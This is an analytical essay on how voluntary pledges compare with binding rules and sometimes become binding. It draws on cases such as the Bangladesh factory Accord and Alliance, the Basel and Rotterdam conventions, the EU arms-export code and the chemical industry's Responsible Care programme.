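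The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, scores countries on nuclear security every few years. Its 2020 index found that improvement had slowed significantly after strong progress between 2012 and 2018, and Neakrase, writing for NTI, linked the slowdown to the loss of the summits. In its next cited index, NTI (2023) found nuclear security "regressing for the first time". NTI reported that scores for international assurances, the steps countries take to show others that their material is secure, had fallen in 21 of the 47 countries and areas with nuclear facilities and risen in only 7. In the 2023 report, as quoted by Daily Pakistan, NTI accused countries of "reneging on their commitments to confidence building and information sharing". NTI's *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* (2026) found that the two largest nuclear powers were going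 backwards while 12 other countries improved.

The timing fits the view that regular summits kept governments working, although relations between Russia and the West were also collapsing, and Russia had already stayed away from the last summit. What happened afterwards also depended on the kind of pledge. Uranium already removed from a country stayed out after the summits ended, but training guards, inviting foreign inspectors and publishing reports require fresh effort every year, and those activities suffered.

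### Two agreements on factory safety in Bangladesh

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Inspectors had found cracks the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. Western clothing companies that bought from Bangladesh came under intense pressure and within three months set up two rival safety programmes, one binding and one voluntary. Because members of both programmes worked in the same industry and country, the two can be compared unusually closely.

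The Accord on Fire and Building Safety was a five-year contract between trade unions and clothing companies, most of them European, including H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara. North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, ran their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. They also signed an agreement with one another, but it mainly obliged them to share the costs, and no union was a party to it.

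| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 companies, and unions | Up to 29 companies |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Control | Equal numbers of company and union representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | A board of company representatives and outside members |
| Reported repairs | About 85 per cent of the hazards from first inspections, by May 2018 | 93 per cent of required repairs, by December 2018 |
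| Sanction on a factory | Members stop buying from it | Members stop buying from it |
| Sanction on a member | Binding arbitration, enforceable in national courts | Expulsion |

The Accord and the Alliance both sent engineers to inspect for structural, electrical and fire hazards, and both published results. The Alliance, which was voluntary, reported completing at least as large a share of repairs. These percentages are weak evidence of which programme did better, because they come from different dates and each organisation counted its own repairs. Many factories also supplied members of both, so a repair that the Accord demanded could improve the Alliance's figures, and vice versa. The Alliance might also have been less thorough without the stricter Accord, to which journalists and unions constantly compared it.

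Under both programmes, a factory owner who refused to install fire doors could lose customers, so neither was voluntary from the owner's point of view. The economist Laura Boudreau showed in a randomised experiment that this kind of pressure can work. The Alliance's members, who had made no enforceable promises to workers, enforced a Bangladeshi law on worker safety committees at some of 84 supplier factories before others. Compliance with the law rose, and some measures of safety improved slightly.

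The Accord added a way to act against the companies. Its members had agreed to ensure that suppliers could afford the repairs. In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought arbitration cases against two clothing companies, whose names remain confidential. They claimed that the companies had neither made suppliers complete repairs on time nor helped to make the repairs affordable. The tribunal, which sat under the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, ruled in 2017 that it could hear the claims. Both companies then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund to support workers.

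Two settlements in five years is a small number for more than 200 companies. Most members may have kept their word, or arbitration may have been too slow and expensive for the unions to use often. The companies that joined the Accord were also more willing to let an outsider judge them than Walmart and Gap, which had objected to its legal liability, and they might have spent more on safety than the others even without a contract. But the two companies that settled had evidently not done what the unions thought they had promised, and under the Alliance the unions could only have complained.

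The Alliance closed on schedule at the end of 2018. Many of the Accord's members signed a successor agreement, and later versions extended the model to Pakistan.

### How much treaties achieve

The record of actual treaties is a more realistic benchmark for pledges than a treaty that everyone obeys. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not.

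The review also examined treaty design and found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature with the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. This fits the experiments, where monitoring and grading did little unless a bad pledge or a broken one also carried a penalty. Unenforced treaties therefore share the weakness of pledges. A government that turns a declaration into a treaty without adding enforcement may spend years on ratification and gain very little.

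Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the treaties that worked did so more through socialisation, as governments absorbed a norm from one another, than through slow legal processes. This finding is more favourable to pledges, because a summit declaration might spread a norm in the same way. However, the review covered only treaties, so it provides no direct evidence that declarations have this effect.

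Selection complicates the study of treaties too. Beth Simmons (2000) found that countries that had accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which forbids restrictions on payments for trade, were less likely to impose such restrictions afterwards. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the Fund had encouraged countries to sign only when they seemed ready to comply. Once she allowed for this, most of the effect disappeared. That same year, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that the commitment made restrictions less likely. Since specialists disagree this much about a precise rule with decades of data, the completion rate for a summit's pledges deserves considerable caution.

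The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of enforcement that worked. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett attributes its success to two provisions. The protocol banned members from trading the chemicals with non-members, so non-members lost customers as membership grew. Rich members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. India had planned to expand production but joined in 1992, as its export market shrank and the payments became available. The protocol raised the cost of staying out, which the penalties in the Singapore experiment did not do.

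Others credit the chemical industry. DuPont, the leading American manufacturer, no longer earned much from the old chemicals and stood to profit from replacements, so the treaty may have demanded only what the company was ready to do. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, remembers a different sequence. At an event on alternatives that he organised in Montreal before the signing, the companies disclosed so little that "it was almost a joke". They believed they had blocked the agreement. After governments signed it, they looked again and found more substitutes than they had expected.

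## How non-binding texts become binding

A pledge that signatories only half keep can still matter if it later becomes a rule that a court, a regulator or a customer can enforce. This is the best argument for accepting a pledge after a crisis. It holds even if the signatories are insincere, because the written standard only has to make a binding one easier to adopt. Non-binding texts have become binding through treaties, European law, commercial contracts and national statutes.

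### Three pathways

Abbott and Snidal (2009) argue in *Pathways to international cooperation* that states seldom move straight to strong cooperation and usually pass through "way stations" first, such as a declaration, a vague undertaking or an agreement among a few countries. The paper describes three such pathways.

Binding international rules can develop in three ways. In the first, governments conclude a treaty with general principles and add specific duties later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little beyond research and the exchange of information, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added limits on the production of ozone-depleting substances. In the second, a small group accepts demanding rules and other countries join over time. Twenty-three countries negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization,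 has more than 160 members. In the third, governments adopt a non-binding text that later becomes binding.

Abbott and Snidal attribute these steps mainly to uncertainty, including doubts about whether other governments can or will do their part and how voters will react. Shaffer and Pollack summarise a similar account by the law professor David Trubek and colleagues, in which officials compare results and share good practice, and their standards "harden into binding rules once uncertainties are reduced".

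Shaffer and Pollack expect non-binding and binding texts to build on each other mainly where powerful states agree, and especially where there is little conflict over who gains and who loses. Treaties on hazardous waste and chemicals are a good test of this claim because governments disagreed so strongly about the first one that it almost failed.

### From the Cairo Guidelines to the Basel Convention

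Stricter rules and local opposition made it expensive to dispose of toxic waste in rich countries during the 1980s. Some firms shipped their waste to developing countries, where, according to Myslicki's *From Cairo to Basel*, disposal could cost a tenth or even a twentieth as much. In 1982 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened experts to write guidelines, which they finished in Cairo in late 1985. The Basel Convention's official history describes the Cairo Guidelines as non-binding and meant mainly to help governments develop national waste policies.

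UNEP's Governing Council approved the guidelines on 17 June 1987. In the same decision, it ordered negotiations on a treaty, according to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2011). Governments therefore used the guidelines as a first draft, much as negotiators had used the IAEA's guidelines after Chernobyl, rather than trying them for some years and finding them inadequate. Myslicki compared the guidelines with the treaty and found counterparts for 11 of the treaty's first 12 articles, including the duty to take back stranded shipments. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had also been working on a binding agreement of their own. When they suspended it in December 1987, the UNEP negotiators took over its waste lists and its shipping document.

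In May 1988, three months after the first negotiating session, Nigerian authorities found drums of Italian toxic waste in Koko, a fishing village in the Niger Delta. De Majo (2020), in *Italy's Poison Ships*, puts the number at more than 2,000, but other counts are much higher. The drums corroded in a farmer's yard and leaked into the soil and groundwater, and several villagers became seriously ill. Nigeria withdrew its ambassador from Italy and seized an Italian ship.

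The treaty talks had already begun when the Koko scandal broke in 1988, although people often remember Koko as what started them. Together with that year's other dumping scandals, Koko changed who attended the talks and what the participants wanted. Only 24 states attended the organisational meeting in October 1987, but almost 80 came to the last session, according to Kummer Peiry's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. Kummer Peiry, who later ran the convention's secretariat, thinks the attention from the scandals also distorted the talks. Most of the international waste trade took place between industrialised countries, but the public debate was almost entirely about shipments from rich countries to poor ones.

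African governments demanded a complete ban on the hazardous waste trade, while industrialised countries wanted to control it, and particularly to keep trading in waste they could recycle. By early 1989 they disagreed so strongly that a session in Luxembourg failed to produce a new draft. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, called informal talks at short notice, and on 22 March 1989 the 116 states at a conference in Basel unanimously adopted the Basel Convention.

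The Basel Convention requires an exporting country to describe a shipment in detail and wait for the written consent of every country it will enter or cross. Governments did not agree on a ban, but they accepted Greenpeace's suggestion that the parties reconsider one at regular intervals. Thirty-five states signed on the day, which *Ending the traffic in toxic waste*, a report published at the time, called exceptionally high. No African state signed, because the governments there considered the text too weak. Britain, Japan, West Germany and the United States held back because they thought it too strict. The parties adopted a ban on exports from rich to poorer countries in 1995, but it took effect only in December 2019.

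The scandal increased the demand for strict rules but also nearly prevented the treaty. Shaffer and Pollack's condition was not met, since the conflict over costs was severe and the United States has never ratified the convention. Governments still concluded the treaty because they had a draft and a fixed conference date, and because they postponed the question they could not settle, as they later did with the Pandemic Agreement.

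### Thirteen years to the Rotterdam Convention

The treaty on trade in dangerous chemicals developed more slowly and is a better example of learning by doing. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization issued a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985. The political scientist Peter Hough connects it with the disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide factory killed thousands of people in December 1984. UNEP followed in 1987 with guidelines on exchanging information about traded chemicals.

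In 1989 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme introduced a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. A government received information about a hazardous chemical and decided whether to accept future imports of it. Officials at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro asked for a binding version of the procedure by 2000. Negotiations began in March 1996 and ended in March 1998, two years before the deadline, and governments adopted the treaty in Rotterdam in September 1998.

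The Rotterdam Convention made binding a voluntary procedure that officials had already used for several years, so its negotiators could draw on that experience. While governments were ratifying the treaty, they agreed to apply the new version of the procedure voluntarily, and more than 170 countries named officials to run it, according to the convention's history. The treaty entered into force in February 2004, and the voluntary procedure ended exactly two years later. The Rio deadline did more than any single scandal to bring the talks to a conclusion. So did the rule itself, under which countries would share information and respect one another's decisions, with no product banned outright.

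### The European code on arms exports

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a series of scandals implicated nearly all of Europe's main arms-producing countries. In one of them, the Bofors affair, companies used false certificates and mislabelled shipments to supply propellant for munitions to both sides of the Iran-Iraq War. Several governments tightened their laws, which gave them a commercial reason to want the same rules to bind the rest of the European Union. *The Impact on Domestic Policy of the EU Code of Conduct* (Bromley, 2008) describes how they pressed other member states to follow, so that their own manufacturers would not lose orders to less scrupulous competitors.

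EU governments adopted the Code of Conduct on Arms Exports in June 1998 as a political commitment without legal force. It contained eight criteria for deciding whether to license a sale, including the buyer's human rights record and the risk that the weapons would end up elsewhere. Under the code, a government that refused a licence told the others why. Any government considering an essentially identical sale had to consult the one that had refused, and then explain its decision to all members.

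Officials built on the code for years by agreeing on a common list of military equipment, writing a guide to interpreting the criteria, and meeting about six times a year to discuss particular buyers. The annual report on exports was public from 1999. Several countries wrote the criteria into their own laws, so parts of the code were binding in those countries well before the EU made the code binding.

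By 30 June 2005 officials had agreed on a text that would turn the EU's code on arms exports into a common position, a foreign policy decision that EU members are legally obliged to follow, but ministers did not adopt it for more than three years. The European Parliament (2008) complained that nobody had officially explained the delay, which it attributed to some governments wanting to lift the EU's arms embargo on China. Bromley named France as the main obstacle. In May 2008 he suggested that China's crackdown on protesters in Tibet that spring might stop governments from linking the two issues, because it had become harder to argue for ending the embargo. Agence Europe's *EU adopts common rules on arms exports and military equipment* (2008) reports that France lifted its veto that December, while it held the Council presidency, and ministers adopted the common position.

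The change made less difference than its supporters had hoped. Governments still applied the criteria themselves, and the EU's Court of Justice has no jurisdiction over common positions, although Agence Europe had reported that the criteria would lead to "automatic export bans". Bromley had pointed out that the substance of governments' duties would stay the same. About fifteen months after the change, Moreau (2010) found in *From a Code of Conduct to a European Common Position* that governments were still approving sales that seemed contrary to the spirit of the rules, apparently for economic or industrial reasons.

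National courts can still use the common position. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court relied partly on its criteria when it ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter aircraft to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision whether to stop the exports belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the export licence. The campaigners who brought the case would have had a much weaker argument with only a voluntary code to rely on.

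### Private security companies and their customers

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. Iraq could not prosecute them because an occupation-era order gave such contractors immunity.

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began talks with governments about private military and security companies in 2006. The talks became urgent after Blackwater guards shot and killed civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square on 16 September 2007. On 17 September 2008, 17 states, including Afghanistan, Iraq, Britain and the United States, completed the Montreux Document. It restates states' existing duties under international law and lists about seventy good practices for hiring, licensing and supervising these companies, but it does not create any legal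 obligations.

Since the Montreux Document was addressed to states, private security companies needed their own text. In November 2010, 58 of them signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which restricts the use of force and requires companies to vet and train their guards and report incidents. About 700 companies had signed by 2013. Signing was easy because nobody was yet responsible for checking compliance. In September 2013, companies, governments and civil society groups founded an association to certify members, monitor them and handle complaints. Only about 135 companies joined at the start. Some of the others had merged or closed, but many had probably wanted to be listed as signatories without being supervised.

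Customers gave the code much of its force. PSC.1, a 2012 American standard, turned the code and the Montreux Document into auditable requirements, and the US Defense Department made compliance a condition of its contracts for armed security abroad. In 2013 the State Department said it expected to require companies bidding for its next worldwide protection contract to belong to the association. Switzerland passed a law, in force since 2015, that requires Swiss-based companies providing security services abroad to join the code. Janet Levit, a law professor whose work Shaffer and Pollack discuss, calls this sort of change "bottom-up" lawmaking, in which an official legal system adopts rules that practitioners wrote for themselves.

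A contract term has two advantages over a treaty: a purchasing department can adopt it without asking another government or a legislature, and a company that breaks it can lose the business. But it applies only if the buyer requires it. A government that hires armed men to avoid scrutiny will not ask them for a certificate, and the code did not restrain Russia's Wagner Group, which fought in several countries. States have discussed a treaty on the industry at the United Nations since 2010 but have not produced one.

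### Human rights principles and national law

The United Nations tried to write rules for multinational companies in the early 2000s, but governments shelved a draft that companies strongly opposed. The political scientist John Ruggie then spent six years consulting states, businesses and campaigners. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the result, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out where their operations and suppliers may harm people, acting to prevent that harm and reporting what they have done.

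Supporters of the voluntary approach argued that it would bring in more states and companies and leave room to experiment. They also expected governments to combine it with binding rules later. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, thinks events bore out the first argument. In this account, governments turned to legislation because many companies were slow to respond to the principles and reports of serious abuses kept appearing.

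The Rana Plaza collapse of 2013 gave campaigners and sympathetic members of parliament in France a chance to press for a binding law. The law, passed in March 2017, requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" covering their subsidiaries and suppliers. A court can order a company to comply, and victims can claim damages. Parliament had also included fines of up to €10 million, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out because the law defined the companies' duties too vaguely to justify punishment. Drafters who borrow language from a declaration can expect this problem, because broad wording that helps everyone agree to a pledge may be too imprecise to support a penalty.

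Germany tried voluntary action before it legislated. A 2016 government plan set a target for at least half of the companies with more than 500 employees to have due diligence procedures in place by 2020. The governing parties agreed in 2018 to legislate if voluntary action proved insufficient. In a 2020 survey, fewer than a fifth of these companies met the standard, and parliament passed a supply chain law in June 2021. The law has applied since 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany and since 2024 to those with at least 1,000.

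Germany offers the clearest evidence of these cases that a pledge can prepare the way for law. The government announced beforehand what would count as failure and how it would respond, then used a survey to measure the results. Without the survey, companies could have kept citing their policies while campaigners kept citing corporate scandals. Lawmakers have since made related use of AI companies' safety frameworks by requiring developers to publish them.

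The European Union adopted its own due diligence directive in June 2024, partly because companies already faced different national laws. It was to cover companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. In February 2025, before any company had to comply, the European Commission proposed weakening the directive, arguing that it would burden European business. Governments and the European Parliament agreed on amendments in December 2025 and completed them early in 2026. The amendments limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, remove the common EU rules on civil liability, and delay compliance until July 2029. For the companies no longer covered, the Guiding Principles are again the main standard unless a national law applies, so the move from voluntary to binding standards can be reversed.

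The Human Rights Council decided in 2014 to begin negotiating a treaty on business and human rights, and governments are still working on it. Most of its supporters are less industrialised countries, as Guruparan notes, while many of the countries where the largest multinationals are based preferred to keep the existing non-binding principles. Shaffer and Pollack would expect this kind of disagreement between powerful and weaker states to keep a text non-binding. National parliaments could go ahead with binding laws because they did not need anyone else's consent.

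### How long hardening takes

| Non-binding text | Binding rule | What moved it | Time to adoption | Time to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo Guidelines, 1987 | Basel Convention | UNEP's order to negotiate, then the dumping scandals | 21 months | Almost 5 years |
| Pesticide code, 1985 | Rotterdam Convention | The deadline set at Rio | 13 years | 18 years |
| EU arms export code, 1998 | EU common position | France lifting its veto | 10 years | 10 years |
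| Private security code, 2010 | US government contract terms | Government buyers after Nisour Square | 2 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Private security code, 2010 | Swiss law | Swiss support for the code | 3 years | 5 years |
| UN Guiding Principles, 2011 | French law | Rana Plaza | 6 years | 6 years |
| UN Guiding Principles, 2011 | German law | The 2020 company survey | 10 years | 11 years |
| UN Guiding Principles, 2011 | EU directive | Differing national laws | 13 years | 18 years, if the 2029 date holds |
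| UN Guiding Principles, 2011 | Treaty | | None after 15 years | |

Non-binding texts became binding fastest when a single buyer could act alone, or when governments had mandated a treaty from the start. The process was slower when it needed the consent of many states, or of one state that was holding out for something unrelated. Even the fast cases took longer than public attention usually lasts, so a pledge needs people who will keep working to make it binding after news coverage fades, such as the officials who met six times a year about arms exports.

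These lags also make recent pledges hard to judge. In 1995, ten years after the pesticide code was adopted, treaty negotiations had not yet begun, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that the code would stay voluntary.

### The space code that failed

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit. The European Union published a draft code of conduct for outer space in December 2008. States would promise to avoid deliberately damaging satellites, to limit debris and to warn one another of dangerous manoeuvres. The code's sponsors hoped that making it voluntary would make it quick to agree. Two years after the Chinese missile strike, an American communications satellite collided with a defunct Russian one.

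The EU had written the first draft of the code largely by itself, and several other governments resented being asked to sign a European text. The United States declined to join that version in January 2012 but offered to help develop an international one. The EU then held three rounds of open consultations, in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg. In July 2015 about a hundred countries came to New York for what the EU had planned as the final negotiations. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa objected that such talks needed a mandate from the UN General Assembly. The meeting became another consultation, and the EU did not pursue the code further.

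The space code failed even as a voluntary pledge, so the question of making it binding never came up. A crisis and a ready draft were evidently not enough. The waste negotiators had disagreed at least as sharply about substance, but UNEP's council had given them a mandate that all sides accepted. Some of the space code's ideas survived in 21 voluntary guidelines on the long-term use of space, which a UN committee adopted in 2019.

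### The missing base rate

The Basel Convention and the German supply chain law show that a non-binding text can lead to a binding one, but not how often this happens. People study the Cairo Guidelines because the Basel Convention followed them, and hardly anyone writes the history of declarations that governments signed and then forgot.

The academic literature has the same weakness. Shaffer and Pollack quote the lawyer Dinah Shelton, who wrote that non-binding texts rarely stand alone and most often serve as a precursor or a supplement to binding law. The remark may well be right, but it comes without a count of how often this happens. Abbott and Snidal observe that cooperation typically advances in steps, but this describes cooperation that succeeded and does not show how often a first step led to nothing further.

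Estimating how often non-binding texts become treaties requires counting all the texts adopted, including those that never became treaties. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of 100 treaties began as non-binding texts. If governments adopted 160 such texts in the same period, half became treaties, and anyone who signs a pledge can reasonably expect a treaty to follow. If governments adopted 4,000, only 2 per cent did, even though the history of the treaties would look the same.

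Nobody knows how many non-binding pledges states have adopted. Researchers can count treaties because the UN Charter requires states to register them, but there is no comparable register of pledges. To estimate how often pledges become binding, researchers would need to identify every pledge adopted in certain years and follow them all for the same period, which would have to be at least fifteen years to catch a case like the Rotterdam Convention. They would also have to decide what counts as becoming binding. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, for example, have led to national legislation but not yet to a treaty, so they would count only if a national statute is enough.

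Well-known crises led to the Basel Concordat on banking, the revised code on radioactive sources, the Vienna Declaration on nuclear safety, and the Paris and Christchurch Calls. None of these five texts has become a treaty, although national regulators have made parts of at least the first two binding. Five famous texts are far too few to show how often non-binding texts become treaties, and the two calls are still recent. But these cases are a reason to doubt that a treaty is the normal outcome.

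Even a reliable rate of how often pledges become binding would not show what the pledges contributed. Some of the binding rules would have been adopted without them, and others might have been adopted sooner. The Basel Convention, for example, might have been adopted anyway on the basis of the OECD's draft.

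## How a pledge can reduce the demand for law

Some binding rules might have come sooner if nobody had offered a pledge first. A pledge can satisfy enough of the people who want a law that they stop asking for one, and companies have sometimes openly hoped for this. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote an official of the American home appliance industry who thought the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". They also cite a 1995 newspaper report that six large Wall Street firms had tightened their controls on selling derivatives to head off legal restrictions. Congress did not regulate most of the derivatives market until 2010, after the financial crash, although the industry also had many other ways to influence Congress.

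### The smallest offer that prevents a campaign

In Maxwell and colleagues' economic model, companies make the same product and pollute while making it. Consumers want the product to be cheap but dislike the pollution. The companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, if any. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive because they must find out how the pollution affects them, organise, and pay for lobbying. If they campaign, the companies lobby against them, and the government requires an amount of clean-up that depends on the pressure from each side.

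Consumers will not campaign if

*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*T*) − *m* − *f*

Here *V* is the voluntary clean-up and *T* is the total clean-up consumers would get if they campaigned anyway. Consumers get a benefit *U* from either amount, would spend *m* on lobbying, and would face a cost *f* to get organised. The companies look for the smallest *V* that satisfies the inequality and offer it if it costs them less than a political fight. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

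| | No offer, consumers campaign | Offer, consumers do not campaign | Offer, consumers campaign anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of clean-up to consumers | 100 | 75 | 105 |
| Consumers' cost of organising and lobbying | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| **Consumers' net gain** | **60** | **75** | **75** |
| Companies' cost of clean-up | 90 | 65 | 95 |
| Companies' cost of lobbying | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| **Companies' total cost** | **105** | **65** | **115** |

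Once the companies have made their offer, consumers gain nothing more by campaigning, so they don't. The companies save 40. They clean up less than the law would have required, but consumers are still better off than if they had fought for the law, because they avoid the cost of the campaign.

The companies offer nothing if consumers would find it too hard to organise a campaign, and have to offer more as organising becomes easier. If it becomes very easy, buying off the campaign may cost more than fighting it, and the companies may again offer nothing and wait for the law. Each company would prefer its competitors to pay for the clean-up, so a trade association that coordinates the offer can prevent a law when separate companies could not.

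Maxwell and colleagues prove that a successful offer leaves both sides better off than the law would have, provided that neither side's lobbying greatly changes the effectiveness of the other's. They conclude that governments should be cautious about funding consumer advocates, since making campaigning cheaper could end a voluntary arrangement that benefits both sides. They do not claim that the result is ideal. With many consumers, each is tempted to leave the lobbying to others, so even the law would have required too little clean-up, and the voluntary offer may require even less.

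The result is harder to apply to pledges because the voluntary step in the model is binding. The companies might build cleaner technology into a factory or sell an environmental group the legal right to decide how they log a forest. A company that only makes a promise can avoid a campaign and then do nothing. In the example, consumers would end up with 0 instead of 60 and would have to start organising again.

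As evidence, Maxwell and colleagues cite seventeen toxic chemicals whose releases in the United States fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although they say no regulation required it. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, even after allowing for income and population. This is consistent with companies cutting pollution because they feared a law, but they may equally have feared bad publicity. Maxwell and colleagues do not identify any law that the cuts prevented.

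### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal in December 1984 damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count versions of the programme in 45 countries by 2000.

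Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. Under the pollution code, companies were to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each could choose its own target. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

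There is some evidence that the companies wanted to avoid regulation. Drawing on the association's formerly confidential documents, Michael Givel argued that Responsible Care was a publicity effort for that purpose. According to a 1990 article cited by Maxwell and colleagues, Union Carbide had used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

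The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their branch of the industry, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that membership did harm, but more confident that it did no good. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, and the decline sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders found it harder to tell a clean company from a dirty one when both belonged to the same programme.

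This comparison has the selection problem that affects most studies of pledges, since companies that expected trouble reducing their pollution might have been keener to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the company's Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent non-member. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of lost progress.

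The exact figure is less certain than it sounds. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants. It found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size in most tests, and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in toxicity-weighted air pollution in several others. None of these studies found that membership reduced the average plant's pollution.

Responsible Care may have done better on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers estimated that membership prevented about 3 serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Managers can prevent some accidents by being more careful, which also saves money on insurance and lawsuits, whereas cutting pollution often requires new equipment that earns nothing. This explanation is sensible, but the estimate is weak. It is significant only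 at the 10 per cent level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. It also implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants did.

The programme later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that its defenders answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that independent certification became compulsory for all members in 2005. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. They could do that research only because a law had forced companies to publish their emissions.

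### The laws that passed anyway

Congress passed that law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), in 1986. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *What is EPCRA?* traces it to public concern after Bhopal. The law requires companies to report their stocks of hazardous chemicals, notify the authorities of accidental releases and help local committees plan for emergencies. American companies adopted Responsible Care three years later, so the programme cannot have displaced this law.

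The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 are a better test, because Congress passed them a year after the American programme began. They authorised an independent board to investigate chemical accidents, although it did not start work until 1998 (EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years*). They also required companies to file plans describing how far an accident at each site might reach and which schools and hospitals it would endanger (Environmental Defense Fund's *Chemical Accident Data Can Help Make Communities Safer*), and they led to binding technology standards for nearly 190 hazardous air pollutants. After the September 2001 attacks, the federal government added security rules for high-risk chemical plants and allowed some of them to submit an alternative programme instead of the standard plan.

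The best-known case of a pledge meant to prevent regulation is weak evidence that such pledges work. The programme's members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and Congress still legislated. Without the programme, the laws might have been stricter or other bills might have gone further, but showing this would take evidence from the legislative debates, and the studies of emissions contain none.

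### Survey experiments

Researchers can test one step of the argument by telling randomly chosen people about a voluntary programme and then asking what laws they want. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) did this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with voters, environmental activists and government officials, the groups that would have to demand, promote or write a law. The activists took part with the help of Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation.

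The experiments covered six environmental issues. The voluntary programme was either broad, with nearly all companies in the industry taking part, or narrow, with about half. It was also either deep or shallow, depending on how much the companies promised to do. Participants then said how far they supported strict government rules on the same problem.

Even shallow programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups when nearly the whole industry joined, but usually not when only half did. An industry that wants to avoid a law would therefore do better with small promises from every company than with large ones from the most willing half. This fits the model, in which companies need to coordinate to prevent a campaign. Low participation may also help explain why Congress was not satisfied with Responsible Care. Most companies in the industry stayed out, although the 130 chemical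 producers that belonged in 1990 were among the largest, and members owned about a third of the plants that King and Lenox studied.

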